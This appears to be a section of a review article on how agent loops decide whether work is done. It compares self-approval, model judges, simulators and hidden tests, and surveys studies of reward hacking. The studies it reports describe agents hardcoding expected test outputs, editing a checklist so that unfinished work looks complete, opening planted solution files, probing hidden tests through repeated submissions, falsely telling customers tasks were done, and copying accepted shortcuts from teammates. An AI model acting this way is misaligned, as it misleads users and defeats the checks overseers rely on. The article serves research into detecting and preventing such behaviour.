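The agent had to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the marketing text and the signup steps. A program simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted how many signed up. Each visitor's chance of signing up depended on four features: whether the page had a clear call to action (such as a signup button), the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The program reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so luck could not make a bad change look good.

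In each round, the agent proposed a change, which went live only if it passed a gate. After a rejection, the site returned to the last accepted version.

With the self-approval gate, a change went live whenever the agent had edited a file and explained why the edit would help. With the judge gate, a model stronger than the agent decided after reading the agent's summary, the full files, their differences from the live version, and its own earlier verdicts. The judge had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default, and watch for decorative additions that could bloat the page and reduce signups. The simulator gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose, and it gave the agent the new figures.

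The judge read the site's files directly, so it was not strictly a transcript-only verifier. It could inspect the page but not its effect on visitors.

The signup count is a useful standard only if the agent can't tamper with it. Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the site's files, but the agent could not reach the simulator. Before every run, they confirmed that the host computer could fetch a secret string from the simulator's server and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output and files for the string in every round and never found it. These checks rule out the obvious ways of copying or altering the count, although the agent could still infer the formula from the figures it received over a long run.

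The main measure, the researchers' "progress-mirage rate", is the share of accepted changes that did not increase signups. A separate monitor recorded signups in every run, including those in which the gate had no access to them. Each gate had three runs of six rounds. No gate could end a run early, so the experiment tests which changes a loop keeps. It bears on stopping only indirectly, in that a verifier that reports progress in every round gives no signal to stop.

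### Errors in both directions

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 30 of its changes (56%) did not help. The first change helped in every run, because the starting page lacked a clear call to action and had too many signup steps. Two-thirds of the 45 later changes did not help.

| Gate | Changes accepted, of 18 | Share accepted of changes without a gain | Share rejected of changes with a gain | Progress-mirage rate | Highest signups | Final signups |
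|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 18 | 100% | 0% | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 9 | 40% | 37.5% | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

(Signups are averages over three runs. The starting page averaged 33.3.)

Under self-approval, signups ended 19% below their best level. In one run, the agent removed two early steps, rewrote the landing page around a clear call to action and dropped a verification step, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added text about the product's popularity, an email field and a customer quote. Each addition follows standard marketing advice, but together they lowered signups to 91, while the loop recorded six improvements in a row.

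The judge was stricter, but it still accepted a restyled header with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. It also wrongly rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, because of suspected broken links.

The judge accepted 62.5% of the changes that raised signups and 40% of those that did not. Its discrimination J was therefore about 0.23, and an acceptance multiplied the odds that a change had helped by only 1.6. Park and Choi write in their discussion that the judge's decisions were effectively independent of whether signups rose, but these rates suggest a weak relation. With only 18 changes, the difference could be due to chance, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge was weak or useless.

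The researchers also ran a control task on which they expected the judge to do well. The page had to meet five stated requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge could check all five in the files, and it accepted every change that made progress and rejected all others. Self-approval still accepted every change, half of which brought no progress. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the judge's acceptances on this task were wrong.

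The simulator gate had given the agent both a verdict on its last change and signup figures that could guide the next one. In a final variant, run three times, the gate returned only accept or reject. Final signups averaged 110.0 without the figures (104, 104 and 122) and 113.0 with them (92, 117 and 130). Results varied enough between runs that the figures may still have a moderate effect, but most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting changes that did not help.

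### The 61-cycle field observation

The idea for the pilot came from a consumer web service that ran an agent loop for about six weeks and 61 cycles. A cycle passed if it produced new analysis, and all 57 evaluated cycles passed. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero. The agent described this stagnation, but the description counted as new analysis, so it passed too. Once an external verifier began to require real-world results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes.

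This is a single anonymised deployment with no comparison case. The criterion for success changed at the same time as the verifier's access to evidence, so either could explain the switch. Park and Choi report that the agent's behaviour changed, but not that signups rose, and they present the case only as motivation. The new verifier also accepted a code commit or a live web address as evidence when the real-world figures were still at zero. An agent could therefore satisfy it by releasing something that nobody used.

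### Does access matter more than judge quality?

Park and Choi conclude that for open-ended goals like signups, the verifier needs access to the real world and a better judge is not enough. Several features of the pilot weaken that conclusion.

The simulator gate accepted a change only when the number used to score the final result rose. As the researchers note, this meant its progress-mirage rate had to be zero and its final page had to be its best. The informative results are the error rates of the other two gates and the control task.

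The "world" in this experiment is also a formula with four inputs. Adding a customer's quotation could make the page longer but could not make visitors trust it, so it could not help. Different weights would have produced different error rates. To defend the design, the researchers cite experiments on real websites in which, by some accounts, about two-thirds of plausible ideas failed to improve the measured outcome. These results support the general pattern, but not the figure of 44%.

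A bigger problem is that the judge could measure the page and count its words but had no information about how much the formula weighted either. A more capable model would also have lacked this information, so the pilot does not really compare access to information with judge quality. The pilot also tested only one judge model, which was shown its earlier verdicts but not whether they were right. A judge with that feedback might have worked out that decoration hurts. The control task doesn't settle the question, because counting five requirements is simpler than predicting signups. A closer comparison would keep the signup task and put the formula in the judge's instructions.

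Real measurements are less helpful than the simulator's. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of a page and about 100 sign up. The difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 13 from chance alone. A gate that accepts any increase would accept a useless change almost half the time and reject a change worth seven extra signups about 30% of the time. For small changes, these error rates are no better overall than those of the judge in the pilot. More visitors or a rule requiring a larger increase would reduce false acceptances.

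External evidence can also be a poor proxy. The agent once removed the email-verification step, and the simulator counted this as a gain of seven signups. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. The analysis counts the rejection as the judge's error, but a real business might well agree with the judge.

The paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, who used one agent model and three runs per gate. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but did not complete the procedure for freezing them, and they later changed the main definition. The original definition counted only accepted changes that left signups exactly the same, so all three gates would have scored zero. The new one makes more sense, since a loss is worse than no change, and they report results under both definitions.

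Despite these objections, the experiments support the narrower conclusion that the agent's claims contained no information about an effect it could not observe, and that reading the files carefully did not make up for the missing measurement. A reliable measurement was enough to protect the best version, even when it gave only a yes or no.

### A judge that detects cheating in code

Results from programming seem to point the other way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, with tests that the agents could read and edit. It looked for reward hacking, such as hardcoded answers or altered tests, using model judges, up to ten held-out tests per problem, and a check for edits to the test files. People reviewed the flagged solutions.

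On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 made no known mistakes as a judge. GPT-5 made one, classifying an honest solution as a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. Held-out tests added little. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and only seven were reward hacking. Of the other seven, three used heuristics that worked on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. In three more cases, Claude's heuristic passed every test, including the held-out ones, but didn't solve the problem in general.

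The judges' good record is based on few cases. The comparison covered 308 solutions, and the researchers counted 12 of them as reward hacking. Judging by the published percentages, only about four of those 12 were on clearly specified problems. Reviewers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions, so any cheating that escaped every method would count as honest work. Gabor and colleagues also expect detection to be harder in larger codebases.

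Park and Choi argue that the two findings are consistent, because a judge is sufficient when the evidence is in the transcript, as with cheating in code, and insufficient when it lies outside, as with signups. The idea is sound, but the evidence only has to be in whatever the verifier reads, which may not be a transcript. The judges in the programming study read the problem and the final program, not a transcript, and a hardcoded answer is easy to see in the program.

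GPT-5's two false negatives are consistent with this version of the argument. Both involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 did not have the tests, so it could not detect that the agent had fitted its program to that test's error.

The two studies also asked their judges different questions. A solution can be free of cheating and still be wrong. On the clearly specified problems, 35% of the solutions from Claude Code and 21% of those from OpenAI's Codex were legitimate attempts that gave wrong results. A loop that stopped as soon as a judge found no cheating would return all of them. The study supports using a judge to detect cheating, but not replacing tests with a judge as the stopping rule.

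Faulty tests also seemed to encourage cheating, perhaps because a test that rejects correct work can leave an agent with no honest way to pass. On nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems and one of the other 145, while Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145.

### Judges that miss false claims of completion

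*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether a full record of the work and an exact specification are enough for a judge to recognise a false claim of success. It used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents changed bookings, processed returns and fixed phone problems, and a program compared the final state of the system with the correct one. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent told the customer that the task was done, for instance by confirming a refund that did not exist in the database.

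Advani asked five models to spot these false successes and measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.64, and adding the full specification of the correct outcome did not improve it (0.63). The judges tended to accept the claims in confident closing messages. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data.

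Advani concludes that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". But the classifiers, unlike the judges, had learned from thousands of conversations labelled with the true outcome. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their scores fell to about 0.7. Much of their advantage therefore came from external evidence collected in advance for the benchmark. A user with a log of checked results could train a similar classifier, but would need new labels for each kind of task.

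Another comparison in the paper overstates the gap. When each method flagged 10% of conversations for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that nearly half the conversations in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10%. The classifiers still lead on AUROC, which does not depend on these proportions. Judges from late 2026 might do better than the models in this test, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

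In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and only 3% of failures included a clear false claim, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. This fits the idea that a second party with access to the system keeps false claims from going unnoticed. But telecom was the only domain where the customer had this access, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

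### Self-reports when the agent can see the result

An agent's own report is more informative when the agent can observe what it has done. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging up a mug. The agents received camera images and feedback from the robot. When an agent finished, it stated whether it had succeeded, and a hidden verifier checked the physical outcome without revealing the result. There were 75 attempts per configuration.

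| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim | Share of all success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 | 3 of 57 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 | 11 of 41 (27%) |

For a loop that stops when the agent declares success, the last column matters most because it shows how often the loop would return failed work. Astra's figure is low because it both judges success more accurately and fails less often.

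When Claude Opus 5 made a claim after a failed attempt, it claimed success 48% of the time in both Claude Code and the benchmark's own software. Its false-claim rate was lower in Claude Code (26.8% against 34.2%) only because it ran out of budget there more often before making any claim. When Astra made a claim after a failed attempt, it claimed success 18% of the time, based on just three false claims.

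Among attempts that ended with a claim, the discrimination J of these self-reports was about 0.8 for Astra and 0.5 for Opus. In the signup experiment, J was zero. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a plausible explanation is the difference in what the models could see. A camera image can show whether a mug is on its hook, while the signup page's files contain no record of how visitors respond to it.

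### Tests, judges, agents and users

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, compares four kinds of verifier for coding agents: tests, judges that score with a rubric, agents that examine the finished software, and users. Most of the experiments concern training, but they still help identify what each verifier can miss.

Tests can show that a program works but not where it came from. In 4.3% of attempts on a set of repair tasks, the agent retrieved an existing solution, for example by looking up the original fix. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Because the copied code may be correct, a verifier would need a record of the agent's actions to detect the copying.

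The Qwen team added a monitor that reads this record and penalises suspicious behaviour during training. On three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the share of attempts that both passed the tests and triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. This result has the same weakness as the simulator gate's perfect score, because the same monitor shaped the agent's behaviour and measured it. A shortcut that the monitor did not recognise would count as clean work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gives its judges a record of what the agent read, wrote and ran, along with scores recomputed on public and held-out data.

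The Qwen team compared static judges of web pages, which saw screenshots or screenshots and code, with an interactive judge that also operated the page. In the interactive judge, a planner lists actions such as clicks and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a model grades the recording together with the code. Under the static judges, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. A judge that operates the page is less likely to reward extra code that does nothing there.

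Letting a verifier run code doesn't help if it fails to do so. The Qwen team also had agents grade complete software projects and compared their grades with the results of each project's original tests. The evaluators could run the code but often just read it, and they passed plausible programs that did not work. Some repaired the code before grading it, and others dismissed failing tests because they considered the program's different behaviour acceptable. With revised instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four versions on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but a longer list of rules then lowered the share to 59.6%. The average loss in test score from wrong picks hardly changed, at 0.086 before the revisions and 0.089 with the best instructions.

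Users know best what they want, but they seldom say when they have received it. In records of professional engineers working with a coding assistant, a model classified 76.6% of the users' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and only 3.5% as positive. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request. A loop that waited for explicit approval would therefore rarely stop. If it treated neutral replies as approval, it would also accept work that the user had not yet checked.

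## Coding agents measured with visible and hidden tests

Researchers can show a coding agent some of a benchmark's tests and hide the rest. The agent revises its program against the visible tests, and the researchers then run the hidden tests on the result. The difference between the two pass rates is an estimate of how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, call this difference the reward hacking gap. With V as the pass rate on the visible tests and H as the pass rate on the hidden ones, it is

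Δ = V − H

For the invoice function, suppose the agent sees 12 tests and 20 others are hidden. The hidden tests combine requirements, such as handling a list that has both missing dates and duplicate invoices. One version of the function passes all 12 visible tests (100%) and 13 hidden ones (65%), a gap of 35 points. Another passes 11 visible tests (92%) and 18 hidden ones (90%), a gap of 2 points. A loop that stops when every visible test passes would return the first version and send the second back for revision.

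The gap is informative only alongside the hidden score, because a bad program can also have a small gap. A function that fails every test has a gap of zero, as did the programs that did not work at all on SpecBench's C compiler task.

A large gap between visible and hidden test scores may mean that the hidden tests are harder, not that the agent gamed the visible ones. If a programmer who had seen neither set wrote a function that passed 90% of the visible tests and 75% of the hidden ones, difficulty alone could account for 15 points of an agent's gap. Zhao and colleagues try to limit this problem by writing hidden tests that combine features the specification requires and the visible tests cover one at a time. A reference program passes both sets, so full marks are possible, but the sets may still differ in difficulty.

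Claude's C Compiler gives some idea of how large the gap between visible and hidden test scores can be when an agent has not optimized for the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a requirement that its own test suite never checked. The 14.5-point gap therefore reflects a real defect that SpecBench's visible tests cannot have caused.

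Hidden tests are also a proxy, because the people who write them can overlook or misread a requirement. A task may also have very few of them. SpecBench's SQL database task has 11, so each one changes the score by about nine points. If a team tries twenty loops and keeps the one with the best hidden score, it is optimising for the hidden tests too.

### A hundred steps of optimisation

Zhao and colleagues first measured the gap on smaller programs, in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 GPU-kernel tasks and 10 algorithm problems. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as normalisation, on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used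 it. For the algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing, the visible score came from a limited set of cases and the hidden score from the full set.

Each run lasted 100 steps and counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs. In kernel runs without any countermeasure, the rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

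This label includes honest work that turned out to be useless. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast saves only 1%, which may be too little to measure. The user didn't get the faster training they wanted, so the run failed, but the model did not necessarily exploit anything.

The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain at step 10, and 57.8 points higher at step 100. The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of reward hacking, but the body of the paper defines them as the difference between the two shares. That difference can grow without any program getting worse, if extra steps help more runs find a visible speed-up but few of those speed-ups carry over to training. Whether or not any programs got worse, someone who watched only the visible score would have had a reason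 to continue long after most of the useful gains had been found.

In four of the five configurations, the model sometimes reviewed its past changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, a warning went into its later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that counted as reward hacking, across all three models:

| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
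|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After an improvement on the best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two configurations reduced the kernel rate by 17 to 19 points. There is no obvious reason why reviews should help after 15% of steps but not after 10% or 20%, so the 15% setting may not work elsewhere. On the algorithm problems, the rate was 21 points higher when each improvement was reviewed, although a few of the ten problems could account for much of that difference. A warning from a review could influence what the model wrote next, but the selection rule was unchanged, so the search still favoured the program with the best visible score.

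### Larger programs and richer tests

SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode on them. Both weak and strong models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models scored much lower on the hidden tests.

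The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's length (the abstract says 28). No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap for a particular task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

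Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote pieces that worked alone but not together. On the SQL task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues count this as part of the reward hacking gap but do not consider it deliberate. The loop accepted an unfinished program, and once all the visible tests passed, it had no feedback left to show that the pieces did not work together.

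The clearest exploit came from a search that kept the best-scoring program. On the compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. The search chose this program over the compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

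Changing the search method did not remove the gap between visible and hidden test scores. One method always returned the last version, another revised a single line of versions and kept the best, and a third explored several branches. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. Codex had its largest gap with the single-line method, and OpenCode with the branching method. More steps did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

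Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more like the hidden ones by adding tests that combined features, with mixed results. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three of the 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler task, however, the richer tests increased the gap by 25 points, and on several other tasks they made little difference. An agent may be unable to build a missing feature even when better tests reveal that it is missing.

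### When the loop itself is under test

A program that takes months to build has to keep its earlier features working as new ones are added. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents manage this, using 112 tasks based on university projects, series of changes to open-source software, and research papers that build on one another. Each task consists of units that depend on earlier units. As the agent works, a separate program takes snapshots of its files and scores each unit once the units it depends on pass their tests. The tests for finished units still apply, so the benchmark also records when later work breaks those units.

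The agent can read the tests that come with the task, so this is not a hidden-test design. However, it does not see the evaluator's verdicts on the snapshots, and it is not told which unit the evaluator is scoring.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, solved 19 of the 112 tasks in a single stretch of work and 28 when an outer loop continued the work. Continuation helped every model that could solve any task, so the first stretch regularly ended while solvable work remained. The kernel experiments had the opposite problem, with later steps adding little of value.

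The loop software also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 and continuation switched on, the number of solved tasks ranged from 8 in mini-swe-agent to 21 in Codex. Li and colleagues found that agents broke some of their earlier work in every loop examined, so an agent that keeps going needs to rerun its old tests as well as the new ones.

### Planted shortcuts and warnings

A gap in pass rates does not show how the agent reached its score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) observed one kind of shortcut directly. It added a folder containing the reference solution and the scoring tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, as if someone had left it there by mistake. Monitoring software recorded whether the agent opened the files. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted shortcuts in text games.

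Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Warning about unintended solutions | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
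| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column of figures the most realistic, because a user can't name a weakness that nobody has found yet. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, perhaps because the warning implied there was something to find, although with one run per task the increase could also be chance. Explicit prohibitions worked much better, but the user has to know what to prohibit. Even with a ban on reading the files, the model in one GLM run reasoned that the ban did not cover running them.

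The figures for runs without a warning are hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the published text of the note only describes the folder's contents. An agent with no other instructions might reasonably have thought it was allowed to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

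Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because the monitor detects only the planted shortcuts. But it also counts cases where the agent opened a file by accident or didn't use what it found. In half of the runs where an agent given the general warning accessed the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore seem to have found the shortcut while exploring, before a long series of failures could have pushed them towards it. Access was more common on harder tasks.

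A model's reward hacking rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on EvilGenie, the set of contest problems with editable tests, and found reward hacking in at most 2% of attempts. On ImpossibleBench, where tests contradict the specification, the rates were 78% to 100%. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of the four on ImpossibleBench but the highest on the planted folders. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports similar variation between games, even for the same type of shortcut.

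### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much a benchmark result can depend on how detected shortcuts are scored. It was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the length of task, in estimated human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

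| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose the model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model therefore reaches 50% at that task length only if cheating counts as success.

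None of the treatments shows what the model could have done without the shortcut. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

A loop that stops whenever the tests pass treats shortcuts most generously, because it returns them as finished work. Hiding the tests does not fully prevent this. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. A loop that allows repeated submissions to a hidden check can therefore reveal that check to the agent.

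### Can a model predict a mistaken acceptance?

To exploit a verifier deliberately, a model has to recognise that its answer is wrong and that the verifier will pass it anyway. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how models acquire this ability in training. They trained seven open models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with deliberate weaknesses for the reward and a complete set to measure true success.

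In the published training curve, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the true pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At intervals, the researchers gave the model a task and a fixed solution and asked it whether the solution was right, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the answers.

The model first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about how to exploit the difference. All three abilities improved before reward hacking was common, and high scores on the questions measuring them predicted more reward hacking later. In one example, the model submitted an incorrect solution at step 40 and judged it correct. At step 140, it submitted the same kind of solution and stated that it did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

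When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, reward hacking declined, but the model could still explain how to exploit the weaker ones. Reward hacking quickly returned when they brought the weaker tests back.

A refinement loop cannot teach this ability in the same way, but a generator may already have it from earlier training, so a false acceptance may not be an accident. Direct questions revealed more of the ability than the model's reasoning during the task did, so a user could separately ask the generator whether its accepted answer solves the task. Beigi and colleagues evaluated models of up to 32 billion parameters on tests they had deliberately weakened, so it is unknown how well such questions would work with a current coding agent.

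### Feedback and accepted shortcuts

Feedback within a single conversation can also lead a model to a shortcut. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a model saw its reward after each attempt and reflected on how to improve, repeating this until the reward reached a threshold. In one task, the model could reach the threshold only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research appeared complete.

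GPT-4o mini did this in 2% of the runs with reflection but never in 10,000 separate single attempts, so more attempts alone can't explain the result. GPT-4o's rate on single attempts was 0.2%. With reflection, the rate reached 97% for one of the stronger models. However, the loop offered no honest way to finish, so the experiment shows how models behave when repeatedly told that honest work is not good enough. It doesn't measure how often ordinary loops create that situation.

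In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a November 2026 preprint, Vaid examined what happens after a verifier accepts a shortcut. The preprint covers 17 experiments, most with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited special cases for test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

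Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents broke it in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid attributed the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who did not read it. Many refinement loops use prompts that give the generator the same information when describing the stopping rule.

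In later rounds, the agents could see their teammates' programs and whether those programs had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a shortcut that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems are easier to cheat on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Vaid therefore also planted records with a fixed number of shortcuts. With no shortcut in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. One passing shortcut raised those rates to 96%, 58% and 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the shortcut and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

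Two of the conditions resemble a loop with a single agent. When the record presented the accepted shortcut as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, while all 84 did when it came from a teammate. When agents were shown six honest programs that had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when shown an empty record. Both a past success with a shortcut and a series of honest failures can therefore make cheating more likely.

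Rejecting the shortcut only partly prevented cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An agent can learn how to pass the test from a rejected program. This matters for loops that keep all earlier drafts in the context, as Self-Refine does. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected program would help.

A fresh context may reduce cheating after an agent has seen a shortcut accepted. Agents that had seen this cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In a larger experiment with networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem, so the effect does not always carry over to new problems.

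Warnings were less effective once the shortcut had been marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test and the shortcut had no label, 20% cheated. When the record already showed the shortcut as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The cheating rates do not apply to loops with sound tests, because all the problems had a faulty test and most of the experiments used a planted shortcut.

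### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests also occur in widely used benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real Python projects and uses tests to check whether an agent has fixed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests could reject a correct solution because of a detail the task did not specify, such as a function's name.

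The audit covered the problems most likely to be flawed, so its flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the 500. Some models had also seen the benchmark's problems in training, which could instead raise their scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew its recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists 731 tasks in the public set, so about 220 of them would be broken at that rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The ranking service Artificial Analysis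 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Flawed hidden tests also distort the gap between visible and hidden scores. If 2 of the 20 hidden tests for the invoice function reject correct code, a perfect function scores 100% on the visible tests and 90% on the hidden ones, a 10-point gap caused entirely by the flawed tests.

A flawed visible test does more harm, because the loop uses it to decide whether to accept an answer. Suppose one of the 12 visible tests expects two invoices in the wrong order. A correct function passes the other 11 tests but is rejected. For this task, the false-rejection rate r1 is 100%, so the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, q(1 − r1), is zero. Any function the loop accepts must be wrong. A better generator does not help, and a larger budget only gives the agent more chances to replace correct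 code with incorrect code that passes.

A test that is too narrow is less dangerous. If it requires a function name that is not in the task description, the error message may include the name. The agent can rename its function, which takes a round but leaves the code correct. If the message does not help, the loop may continue until the budget runs out. A user who accepts only passing programs would then discard correct work.

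The budget and a way to stop without passing the tests therefore matter even when the agent is capable and honest. Vaid's agents could end the task by reporting the faulty test, and most of those working alone did not cheat. But every condition included this option, so the experiments did not isolate its effect. An agent that is allowed to dispute tests might also blame a sound one to avoid difficult work, so a person or a verifier with access to the specification has to check the disputed test before the loop treats the task as finished.

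## Stopping rules in deployed coding tools

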